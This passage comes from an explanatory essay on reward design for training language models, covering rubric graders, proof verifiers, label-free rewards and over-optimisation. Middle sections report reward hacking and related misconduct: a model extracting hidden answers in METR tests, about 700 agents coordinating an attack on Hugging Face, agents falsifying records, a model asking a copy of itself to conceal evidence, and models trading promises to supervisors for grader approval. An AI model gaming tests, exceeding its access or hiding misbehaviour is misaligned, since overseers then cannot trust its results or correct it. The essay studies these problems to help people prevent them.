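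| Rubrics that a model wrote without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubrics that a model wrote from reference answers | 35.9% |

A model given a reference answer could therefore draft rubrics about as useful as the physicians'. Rubrics drafted without the reference answer scored about 4 points lower, and using a larger model to draft them made up only part of this loss. In a related test without reference answers, rubrics from a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters led to a score of 31.9 per cent, compared with 32.7 for rubrics from a Qwen model ten times larger and 34.2 for those from GPT-4o, the best drafter. The paper treats reference answers as a stand-in for expert guidance, though it notes that experts or stronger models may have written them.

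GPT-4o-mini graded the answers both in training and in the final test, so the trained models may have partly learned to write answers that this grader scores highly. But training with rubrics also improved results on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test whose scores depend little on the grader. The relative gain over training with the grader but no rubric was up to 7 per cent there and up to 31 per cent on HealthBench.

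Researchers have since found rubrics useful even in subjects where a program can check the result. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes rubrics that penalise faulty steps in mathematical solutions that reach the right answer. It also cites work in which combining checkable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open-ended questions did better than using either alone.

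### Graders that reason before they score

A conventional reward model reads an answer and outputs the same number every time, so a developer gains nothing by running it again. Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek and Tsinghua University trained a grader, DeepSeek-GRM, that writes out its judgement in words and can reach a different verdict each time. It reads a question and one or more answers, writes its own principles for judging them, criticises each answer against those principles, and scores each from 1 to 10. To use more compute, the researchers run it up to 32 times and add up the scores. A second model, the meta reward model, can rate the judgements so that only the better half count.

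Nobody writes the principles for each question. The training data consist of questions with answers and labels that identify the best answer. When the grader compares several answers, it receives +1 if it scores the best one highest and −1 otherwise. Training therefore favours principles that lead to the right verdict. The labels provide the training signal, as the game's result did for AlphaZero.

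DeepSeek-GRM's average score across several reward-model benchmarks was 67.9 with one sampled judgement, 70.6 with 8 and 71.0 with 32. When a meta reward model was used to select which judgements to count, the average was 72.0 with 8 and 72.8 with 32. Going from 8 judgements to 32 added only 0.4 points without the meta reward model, and using it to select among the 32 added another 1.8. GPT-4o scored 71.3.

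Liu and colleagues also compared voting with using a larger model and with reasoning for longer. On one benchmark, 32 votes from their 27-billion-parameter grader roughly matched a single judgement from a 671-billion-parameter model. On a sample of 300 questions, R1, which reasons at length before it answers, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter model that had been trained to grade but reasoned less. R1 was a general reasoning model without that training, so long reasoning might still help a trained grader. Written judgements were less accurate than a conventional reward model built on the same base when questions had verifiably correct answers. The conventional model scored 66.7, while DeepSeek-GRM scored 63.2 even with 32 votes and the meta reward model.

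A verdict can also depend on irrelevant details, such as which answer comes first, so Liu and colleagues shuffle the answers before each judgement. Shuffling prevents a preference for the first position from consistently favouring one answer, but the preference still adds noise to each verdict. To build the training data for R1's helpfulness grader, DeepSeek had an earlier DeepSeek model judge each pair of answers four times with the order assigned at random, averaged the results, and kept only the pairs with a difference of more than 1 point. It also kept the preferred and rejected answers similar in length overall, so that the grader would not simply learn to prefer long answers.

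The content of the criteria also matters. In a preliminary experiment, Liu and colleagues asked Gemma-2-27B, the model on which they later built their grader, to judge a set of difficult conversations. It picked the better answer 59.1 per cent of the time with no principles, 64.0 per cent with principles it had written itself, and 68.0 per cent with GPT-4o's principles, filtered to keep those that had led to correct verdicts. GPT-4o gained nothing from its own unfiltered principles, scoring 75.9 per cent with them and 76.1 per cent without, and reached only 77.8 per cent with the filtered ones. Some of the filtered principles may have helped by hinting at the correct verdicts. The filter also required knowing those verdicts, which a developer working on a new subject would not have until someone supplied them.

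### A verifier with its own verifier

DeepSeek built a neural grader for mathematical proofs ten months after explaining why it avoided such graders for reasoning. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) argues that checking final answers is not enough, because a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning and many problems ask for a proof and have no final answer.

The team wrote a rubric with three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omissions, and 0 for a fatal flaw. They collected 17,503 competition problems, had a model write proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a random sample. Then they trained a verifier to read a problem and a proof, list any faults, and predict the mathematicians' score. If the mathematicians gave a proof the score s and the verifier predicted s′, its reward was

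R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

This reward has a loophole, because a verifier that correctly gives a bad proof a 0 earns the full reward even if it invented the fault it reports. Mathematicians therefore also scored a set of the verifier's analyses, and the team used these scores to train a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. The verifier's reward became the product of R_score, the meta-verifier's mark and a format check, so a correct score based on an invented fault could earn nothing. The meta-verifier's average mark for the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores remained as accurate as before.

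The team then trained a model to write proofs, with the verifier supplying the reward. This model also had to assess its own proof, because the team had noticed that it tended to rate its proofs as correct even when the verifier could easily find faults. The proof counted for 0.76 of the total reward and the self-assessment for 0.24. The model therefore receives more reward for reporting a fault than for omitting it, and the most for fixing it. If a proof deserves 0, the model receives 0.24 for a self-assessment that gives that score and describes the fault accurately. If it rates the proof as perfect, its prediction is off by a full point and it receives nothing. If the proof is correct and the model rates it as correct, it receives 1.

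As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot the remaining errors, so the team automated the labelling. The verifier analyses each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checks each reported fault several times. A fault counts only if most of the checks confirm it. If enough of the analyses that gave the lowest score pass this check, the proof receives that score. If no analysis finds a genuine fault, the proof receives 1. The team discards undecided proofs or sends them to mathematicians. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the team reports that the automated labels agreed well with experts' judgements.

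The procedure relies on the fact that checking a reported fault is easier than finding one. If a single analysis has a 20 per cent chance of catching a certain error, 16 independent analyses have a 97 per cent chance of catching it at least once. The meta-verifier then has to confirm that the error is real. But if the verifier cannot detect a certain kind of error, all 16 analyses will miss it and the proof will enter the training data as correct.

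The finished system solved 5 of the 6 problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition where the best human score was 90. It used a lot of compute, starting with 64 candidate proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refining the best candidates for up to 16 rounds. Mathematicians graded the final proofs, which makes these results more convincing than the team's comparison with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 in-house problems. DeepSeek's verifier graded that comparison, and DeepSeek had trained its proof writer to score well with that verifier.

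### Rewards without an outside label

Every grader described so far relied at some stage on reference answers, preference labels or expert scores. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses none of these. Its method, test-time reinforcement learning, has a model answer each question 64 times and treats the most common answer as correct. Answers that match it receive a reward of 1, and all others receive 0. The model trains on these rewards, then repeats the process. People supply the questions and a rule for deciding when two answers are the same.

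After training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a specialist mathematics model, improved from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent on AIME 2024 and from 46.7 to 83.4 per cent on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition-style problems. Llama-3.1-8B, from another model family, improved from 48.6 to 63.7 per cent on MATH-500. These models trained on the test questions without the answers, so their scores are not comparable with those of a model that has never seen the questions. But when Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on one benchmark, it also improved on others.

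In one of the experiments, a model was trained on labels from its own majority votes. By the end, its average attempt scored more than 20 points higher than its original majority vote. That original vote was not a limit because the model voted again throughout training, so better answers produced better labels.

The method worked even on questions where the majority vote was often wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of the questions, yet 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. When the majority answer is wrong, any different wrong answer still correctly receives a 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

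The figure can be high even when the vote picks a wrong answer. Suppose that, out of 64 attempts, 11 share the same wrong answer, 6 are right, and the other 47 are scattered among different wrong answers. The vote picks the answer shared by the 11. The 47 scattered attempts correctly receive 0, so 73 per cent of the rewards are correct. But the 11 attempts that receive a 1 are all wrong, and training makes answers like them more likely and correct answers less likely. Any useful learning has to come from questions where the vote was right.

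Later papers describe this failure in more detail. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular wrong answer gains a larger share of the vote with each round, and corrects this by checking answers with external tools. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that when a small model answered each MATH-500 problem 64 times, its most frequent answers were generally right and its rarest mostly wrong, but those in between could be either. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that the reward is reliable only while the correct answer holds the majority. Using more votes per question makes the leading answer easier to identify but does not make it correct.

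Majority voting also needs answers that a program can count. *Learning on the Job* (2025) notes that it suits subjects such as mathematics and multiple-choice tests, where equivalent answers look alike, but not programming, where two correct solutions may have almost no lines in common. Essays and medical advice would be even harder to compare. Majority voting therefore removes the need for an answer key mainly in subjects where answer keys are relatively easy to write.

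### Random rewards that raised scores

A further problem came to light when another group replaced correct rewards with useless ones. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with five different rewards and measured the change on MATH-500:

| What earned a reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Matching the correct answer | 29.1 |
| Matching the model's majority answer | 27.1 |
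| Matching an answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin flip | 21.4 |
| Putting any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin flip, which contain no information about mathematics, produced almost three quarters of the gain that rewards for correct answers did. The same coin-flip rewards mostly failed on Llama and OLMo models, some of which got worse.

The group traced part of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing out its reasoning as Python code, which it did in 65 per cent of its answers before this training, although it could not run the code. It was right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did this and 28.0 per cent when it did not. Training with useless rewards raised the share of such answers to about 90 per cent or more, and accuracy rose with it. In a revised version of the paper, the group attributes this to the training algorithm's limit on how far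 one update can change the probability of a piece of text. The limit introduces a bias, so the effects of random rewards do not cancel out exactly, and what remains can strengthen the model's existing habits.

Others suspect that the model had already seen the test. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) cites an experiment in which models received the first 60 per cent of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest exactly for 54.6 per cent of the problems, and Llama-3.1-8B for only 3.8 per cent. On AIME 2025, whose questions were written after the models' training data ended, the useless rewards brought little or no gain, and rewarding correct answers still worked clearly better. A third group thinks the bias in the algorithm is too small to explain the effect, and also reports gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family. *Checking the Checkers* considers the question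 open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and settings.

The prompt alone can account for part of a gain. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply lowered the scores of Qwen's base models, and that much of the apparent improvement from training only restored what the models could already do without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to several reinforcement learning papers on related grounds, arguing that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a few worked examples in the prompt, which require no training.

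*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) tested snapshots of models from different stages of their initial training. Early snapshots barely improved with either correct or random rewards. Later ones improved with correct rewards, and some from an intermediate stage also reached high accuracy with random rewards. This fits the view that random rewards can only bring out abilities the model already has.

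In the *Spurious Rewards* experiment, label-free majority voting beat the coin-flip reward by less than 6 points, so most of its 27-point gain may have had nothing to do with the votes. The group also retested TTRL on ten models. It worked consistently on Qwen models but often brought no gain on others, a less favourable result than Zuo and colleagues' own tests on Llama. Label-free training may still be an inexpensive way to bring out an ability, but a higher score on one model family is poor evidence that the model learned anything from its own votes. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing on several families and including a random reward as a control.

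The finding weakens the rubric results less. Gunjal and colleagues also used a Qwen model, but they trained it with several rewards and compared the outcomes. Training on only the grader's overall mark left the model's health score 12 points below the best rubric result. The scores would have been about the same if any reward could have produced the gain.

### What people still provide

Models now do most of the work of applying criteria to individual answers, and they increasingly draft the criteria too. A physician no longer has to read 16 answers to each of 20,000 questions, and may not have to write the 20,000 rubrics either. Most of the remaining human work happens before training starts, which makes it harder to see. For DeepSeek's proof system, the team decided that a proof with a small gap deserves half marks, and mathematicians scored enough proofs and analyses to teach the graders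 to apply that standard. With rubrics, a good reference answer improved the result more than a drafting model ten times larger did. Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, also have subject-matter experts guide the rubrics they use to train agents.

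## What stronger optimisation does to a flawed reward

DeepSeek limited R1's training against learned reward models to avoid reward hacking. The same reasoning is the main argument that compute makes careful reward design more important. Training searches for whatever scores highest. If the reward contains an error, a short search may never find an answer that exploits it. A longer search probably will, and training will then reinforce that answer because it scores well. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) calls this "optimization amplification" and treats it as one of three forces that together produce reward hacking.

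Suppose a grader gives top marks to one kind of bad answer, which the model writes once in a thousand attempts. A developer who samples 10 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one has about a 1 per cent chance of keeping a bad one. With 1,000 samples the chance is 63 per cent, and with 5,000 it is over 99 per cent. The grader is equally accurate in all three cases, and because it misjudges only one ordinary answer in a thousand, it would pass almost any accuracy test.

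### The over-optimisation curves

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimised a language model against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

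They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's score is the reward. The gold score rose at first and later fell, following a different curve for each method:

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n selection

R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

R is the gain in gold score over the starting model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answers have moved from those of the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over the new answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each one has become. The coefficient α sets how quickly the gold score rises with distance, and β sets how strongly over-optimisation lowers it. Each method has its own α and β.

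For best-of-n selection, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The table uses α = 1 and two values of β, all chosen for easy arithmetic.

| Answers sampled (n) | Distance d | True gain with β = 0.2 | True gain with β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.18 | 0.90 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| 1,400 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.87 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.58 | 1.02 | 2.30 |

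The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, which gives d = α/2β and a gain of α²/4β. With β = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, and drawing a million samples gives a worse answer than drawing a hundred. Halving β doubles the peak gain to 2.5 and moves the peak to around 200 billion samples, so in practice more sampling keeps helping. The quality of the reward therefore determines whether extra compute helps or harms.

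Larger reward models had a lower β under both methods, so some of the protection against over-optimisation can come from compute. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the size of the reward model. But with fewer than about 2,000 labelled comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Gao and colleagues also considered why the true score falls. If the proxy's score were the true quality plus independent random noise, part of the search would go into picking answers with lucky noise. If the noise and the quality were both normally distributed with equal variance, half of the apparent gain would be real. But the true score would still rise whenever the proxy's score did, so this kind of noise cannot explain the fall. They attribute it mainly to answers unlike those the reward model saw in training. For example, a reward model may learn from ordinary answers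 that longer ones tend to be better, and keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where length helps. Additional compute can then make the answers worse.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. However, the study leaves out any gap between what raters approve and what people want, because it defined the gold model's verdicts as correct. The researchers also thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and warned that the laws might not hold for models that could.

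### How the laws have held up

Some later methods train a language model directly on people's preferences, with no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well when GPT-4's judgements are the measure of true quality. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) found that over-optimisation in best-of-n selection was worse when the proxy had learned from noisy labels or from fewer labels. In some cases the true score fell from the start. A softer selection rule that does not always take the top answer could reach the same peak and then stay almost level if its strength was well chosen.

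Gao and colleagues had found that more comparisons helped, but not a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. The largest achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence the developer allows. Whichever of log M and K is smaller sets the limit. The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The researchers tested it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, raising M from 600 to 300,000. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak true score. A curve based on log M explained 99.0 per cent, so that experiment barely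 separates the two. It does rule out growth in proportion to M, which explained only 57.1 per cent.

According to this law, optimising beyond a K of about log M gains nothing and risks over-optimisation. In best-of-n selection, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of samples worth drawing grows at most roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. A developer with more compute therefore needs more labels to use it, which supports the view that compute raises the value of human judgement.

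But labels have steeply diminishing returns too. A developer with 600 comparisons would need about 130 billion to double the limit they set, because log M has to quadruple. Nobody will collect that many by hand. But the law covers only more comparisons of the same kind, so we can't use it to estimate how much a better criterion or a program that checks the answer would add.

### Larger models and harder tasks

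More compute also allows larger models, but it is less clear that a larger model exploits a given reward more. Gao and colleagues compared language models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger model started out better and gained less from optimisation, but both reached their best true score at almost the same KL divergence, with nearly the same gap between proxy and true scores.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar result for medical answers graded by GPT-4o-mini, the grader that Gunjal and colleagues used. A panel of three much stronger models then regraded the answers. The panel gave higher marks to larger models, up to 32 billion parameters. But at every size, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini newly credited during training, and that share grew at a comparable rate. The loss in real quality was small.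 The version with the highest training score, from the end of the run, scored between 0.45 and 1.81 per cent lower with the panel than the version the panel rated best.

Two other experiments found opposite effects of model size on reward hacking. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), hacking appeared only in models large enough to show, when asked, some understanding of how to fool the evaluator. The hacking rate was 0.48 for a 7-billion-parameter model and 0.65 for a 14-billion-parameter one. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that hacking declined with size, and declined further when the reward took the answer into account. With that reward and clean data, a 32-billion-parameter model still hacked at a rate of 11.9 per cent. One possible explanation is that some exploits require an understanding of the grader that small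 models lack, while small models use others to make up for an ability that larger models have.

Task difficulty may matter more than model size. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five recent models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on text games in which hacking can be verified. For most models and games, hacking became more frequent as the task got harder. Instructions to obey the rules reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. When models kept a memory between games, those that had started hacking tended to continue.

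Harder tasks are also a problem for training, because hacks can make up a larger share of the rewarded attempts. Suppose a model hits on a hack in 5 per cent of its attempts. If it solves the task honestly in another 60 per cent, about 8 per cent of the rewarded attempts are hacks. If it solves the task honestly in only 2 per cent, 71 per cent of the rewarded attempts are hacks, and training mostly reinforces hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted tasks that models can just barely solve, because models learn little from easy ones. Loopholes do the most damage in these barely solvable tasks, and developers need ever harder tasks as models improve.

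### GPT-5.6 Sol and the July agents

Cheating can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026), which evaluates frontier models, had this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

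METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. Its result for the model depended heavily on how it scored the cheating attempts.

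| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure may underrate the model, which might have solved the task honestly if it had tried. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it did not do. Excluding such attempts removes the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far ahead of its rivals, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. More attempts by the model would have narrowed the intervals, but people would still have had to decide what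 counts as a success.

In July, agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol and other OpenAI models attacked a real company, Hugging Face, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal its answers. Many of the agents had impossible tasks because of a flaw in the test. They also believed that the scorer would check whether they had obtained their answers legitimately, although as far as METR understands, OpenAI had not built such a check.

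Brad Knox, one of the researchers behind the Hungry Thirsty experiments, examined the test's scoring with two co-authors. They found that an agent that could not solve its task received the same failing score whether it admitted this or got caught cheating, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*, which relays a report by Fortune magazine. Knox thinks this probably contributed to what happened.

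His point can be put as a sum. Suppose a pass is worth 1, an honest failure 0, and getting caught −c, and an agent with an impossible task would get away with cheating with probability q. The expected score from cheating is

q − (1 − q)c

With no extra penalty, c is 0 and any chance of success makes cheating worthwhile. To make honest failure the better choice, the penalty has to exceed about 0.11 if q is 0.1, and 9 if q is 0.9. A designer could easily have added a penalty, which no amount of compute used on the agents would have supplied. But the penalty also gives an agent more reason to get better at hiding, as Byrnes warned about penalties for lying, and the better it hides, the larger the penalty has to be.

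### What models learn from hacking

The incentive in that calculation affects only an agent that cares about its score. The July agents were taking a test, and test scores do not normally change a model's weights, so any tendency to pursue high scores would have to come from earlier training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, provides evidence that reinforcement learning can create this tendency.

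When the grader rewards what developers want, a model that follows its developers behaves the same as one that follows the grader. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. If a model ignores what the grader rewards, the documents' description of the grader should make little difference to its behaviour.

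The researchers applied this to snapshots of OpenAI's o3 from a capabilities-focused training run with no safety training. An early snapshot broke the promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 24 per cent when it had learned the opposite. A late snapshot broke it 87 and 9 per cent of the time, respectively, so more reinforcement learning had widened the gap from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average, although the strength of the trend varied. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, the model's choices changed comparatively little over the run.

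These snapshots differ from the o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. But Højmark and colleagues point out that the usual remedy, training on more varied tasks, may fail. A model that correctly predicts what each grader rewards will score well on all the tasks, so training doesn't push it to change.

They also tested versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests. Beliefs about the grader shifted the original model's behaviour by 33 percentage points on average, and the cheating versions' behaviour by 86. Learning to exploit one kind of grader had made the model more responsive to graders in general.

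This fits earlier work at Anthropic. Højmark and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that training a model on overt reward hacking made it misbehave more in situations unlike its training. According to Financiarul, Anthropic also repeatedly rewarded a model for exploiting known loopholes and then placed it in new simulations. The model became more willing to break rules, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the right answers. MacDiarmid and colleagues also studied a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, which narrows the gap between what the developer asks for and what the reward favours. For instance, the developer can tell the model during training that exploiting the loophole is acceptable, so the model has less reason to learn that defying instructions is rewarded.

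If hacking spreads in this way, a faulty reward does harm beyond the task that contains it. A few loopholes among thousands of training tasks would then do more harm than wasting a small percentage of the training effort.

### Errors that nobody notices

There is good evidence that developers can reduce hacking. Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named robustness against reward hacking as a key quality of a training task, but the two also report that models had become better at not hacking over the past year. AI security company Gray Swan has since tested leading models in 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives hacking rates of 0.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluations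 less often* reports that models from those two companies took the top seven places. Gray Swan says it funds its public tests itself.

OpenAI had therefore gone from the most cheating METR had detected in a public model to the lowest rate in Gray Swan's comparison. The tests differ, so the size of the improvement is unknown. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI claims that the model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to get around controls. OpenAI then decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, citing safety concerns, so progress was not steady. Hacking rates vary widely among recent models, which suggests that hacking depends heavily on how a developer trains its models and is not an automatic result of using more compute.

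Developers also have a commercial motive to fix this cheating, because customers will not pay for code that merely passes its tests. A company that must fix one model's cheating before it can sell the next will spend money on the problem, and it can use its better models as better graders. These efforts should work well for faults that customers or developers can see, but less well for faults they can't.

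*Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) describes one harmless fault of this kind, which OpenAI discovered by accident. Its models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors, and after the launch of GPT-5.1 the word "goblin" appeared 175 per cent more often in ChatGPT's answers. No drop in an evaluation score pointed to a cause. OpenAI investigated the model's verbal habits after users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and a researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins asked for them to be included.

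The cause was a reward for a playful "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2 per cent of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward gave higher scores to answers that mentioned these creatures. Answers with that personality made up only 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7 per cent of the mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers without the personality, probably in part because OpenAI reused model-written answers as training data. GPT-5.5 started training before anyone found the cause, and it had the habit too.

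OpenAI found the faulty reward by having its coding agent compare outputs that contained words such as "goblin" with outputs that did not. This is a good example of tools improving along with capability. But somebody first had to tell the agent to look for goblins, and people had noticed them only because the word is strange. A reward that slightly favoured overconfident medical advice could have spread in the same way without anybody noticing.

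*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) studies a simple case of a flawed reward. A language model has to convert six symbols into six pairs of digits, but the program that assigns the reward checks only the last pair. If eight attempts all get the last pair right, they receive the same reward, so the algorithm learns nothing from them, even if some are entirely correct and others have ten wrong digits. More attempts cannot reveal the difference, because in this experiment information about the whole answer enters training only through separate audits. Somebody has to decide to run those audits and choose what they check.

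Human approval doesn't always provide such an audit. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites research in which training on human feedback made models more persuasive, so that evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. Developers may even have a commercial incentive to tolerate these errors, because customers who accept a wrong answer are satisfied with it.

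Scale also makes auditing harder. Companies now run tens of thousands of training exercises at once, according to Financiarul, and rely on other models to set up and monitor them. People may watch the scores rise without seeing what the model is learning. METR had the same trouble with the July agents. It had more than a thousand very long transcripts to examine and left much of the reading to AI agents that it calls "often-unreliable". About 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained small-scale falsification of records by the agents.

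METR was somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see, since a company that catches and reports overt faults would probably catch worse ones too. It partly credits OpenAI's decision not to train against the model's written reasoning, which leaves the model less reason to hide its intentions there. But METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they might have learned to evade detection. In incidents that OpenAI had shared, the model had already tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR says evaluators would need deep access to a company's internal systems to find out whether the improvement was real, and ordinary pre-release tests don't provide that access.

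## Whether more compute raises or lowers the value of hand-built tasks

A developer can guard against flawed rewards by paying people to test each training task thoroughly before using it. Whether this is worth the money depends partly on how much compute bad tasks would otherwise waste. Mechanize, a company that sells software engineering tasks to AI laboratories, argues that this waste is now large enough that cheap tasks cost developers more than they save.

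### What a cheap task costs

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, set out the company's reasoning in August 2025. They measure computation in tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes, and price it at $15 per million. xAI charged customers that much for the output of its model Grok 4, so a company that uses the same computing time for training gives up roughly that much in sales. One attempt at a task from SWE-bench Verified took about 20,000 tokens. Attempts at the newest training tasks already averaged around 100,000, and Epoch AI had observed that attempts were getting five times longer each year, which pointed to 500,000 tokens a year later. The cost of training on one task would then be:

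- $7.50 for one attempt (500,000 tokens at $15 per million)
- $480 for one training run with 64 attempts, the number DeepSeek used for R1
- $2,400 for five training runs

The essay's conservative guess is that a laboratory reuses a task five times in research and production. Some reuse is plausible, because most research compute goes into experiments. Epoch AI found that final training runs accounted for a minority of research compute spending at each of three companies, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai.

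Erdil and colleagues conclude that it makes little sense to pay only $100 for a task that will use $2,400 of compute. They predicted that within about a year labs would pay a few thousand dollars per task when training their flagship models. They also expected labs to move from machine-generated tasks and low-paid contractors to full-time experts who spend months building knowledge of a subject. Mechanize sells the kind of task that labs would then want.

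The argument relies on data and compute being complements, meaning that spending on one is largely wasted without enough of the other. This is a good reason not to spend next to nothing on tasks, but it does not show that the two amounts should be similar. A simple model makes the trade-off clearer. Let P be the price of a task, C the compute spent on it, and s the share of such tasks that teach the model something. The cost of each useful task is

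(C + P) / s

Suppose that 30 per cent of $100 tasks and 80 per cent of $1,000 tasks are useful. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the comparison changes with compute.

| Compute per task | Cost per useful task at $100 | Cost per useful task at $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $667 | $1,375 |
| $440 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| $800 | $3,000 | $2,250 |
| $2,400 | $8,333 | $4,250 |

The two options cost the same per useful task when (C + 100)/0.3 = (C + 1,000)/0.8, which gives C = $440. Above that, the $1,000 option is cheaper per useful task. At C = $2,400 it costs about half as much, because the developer wastes less compute on useless tasks.

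However, the model assumes that a developer spends the full $2,400 on every useless task. If the developer can recognise a useless task after spending only c on it, and then drops it, the cost of a useful task becomes

(P + c) / s + (C − c)

The second part is the same for both kinds of task, so the more expensive kind is better value only if c is above $440. On Mechanize's figures, a developer could drop a task after the first run of 64 attempts if they all got the same score. That run costs $480, which makes the more expensive kind slightly better value, at $3,770 against $3,853 for the cheaper kind. If the developer first tried every task eight times, at $60 per task, the cheaper kind would be better value, at $2,873 against $3,665.

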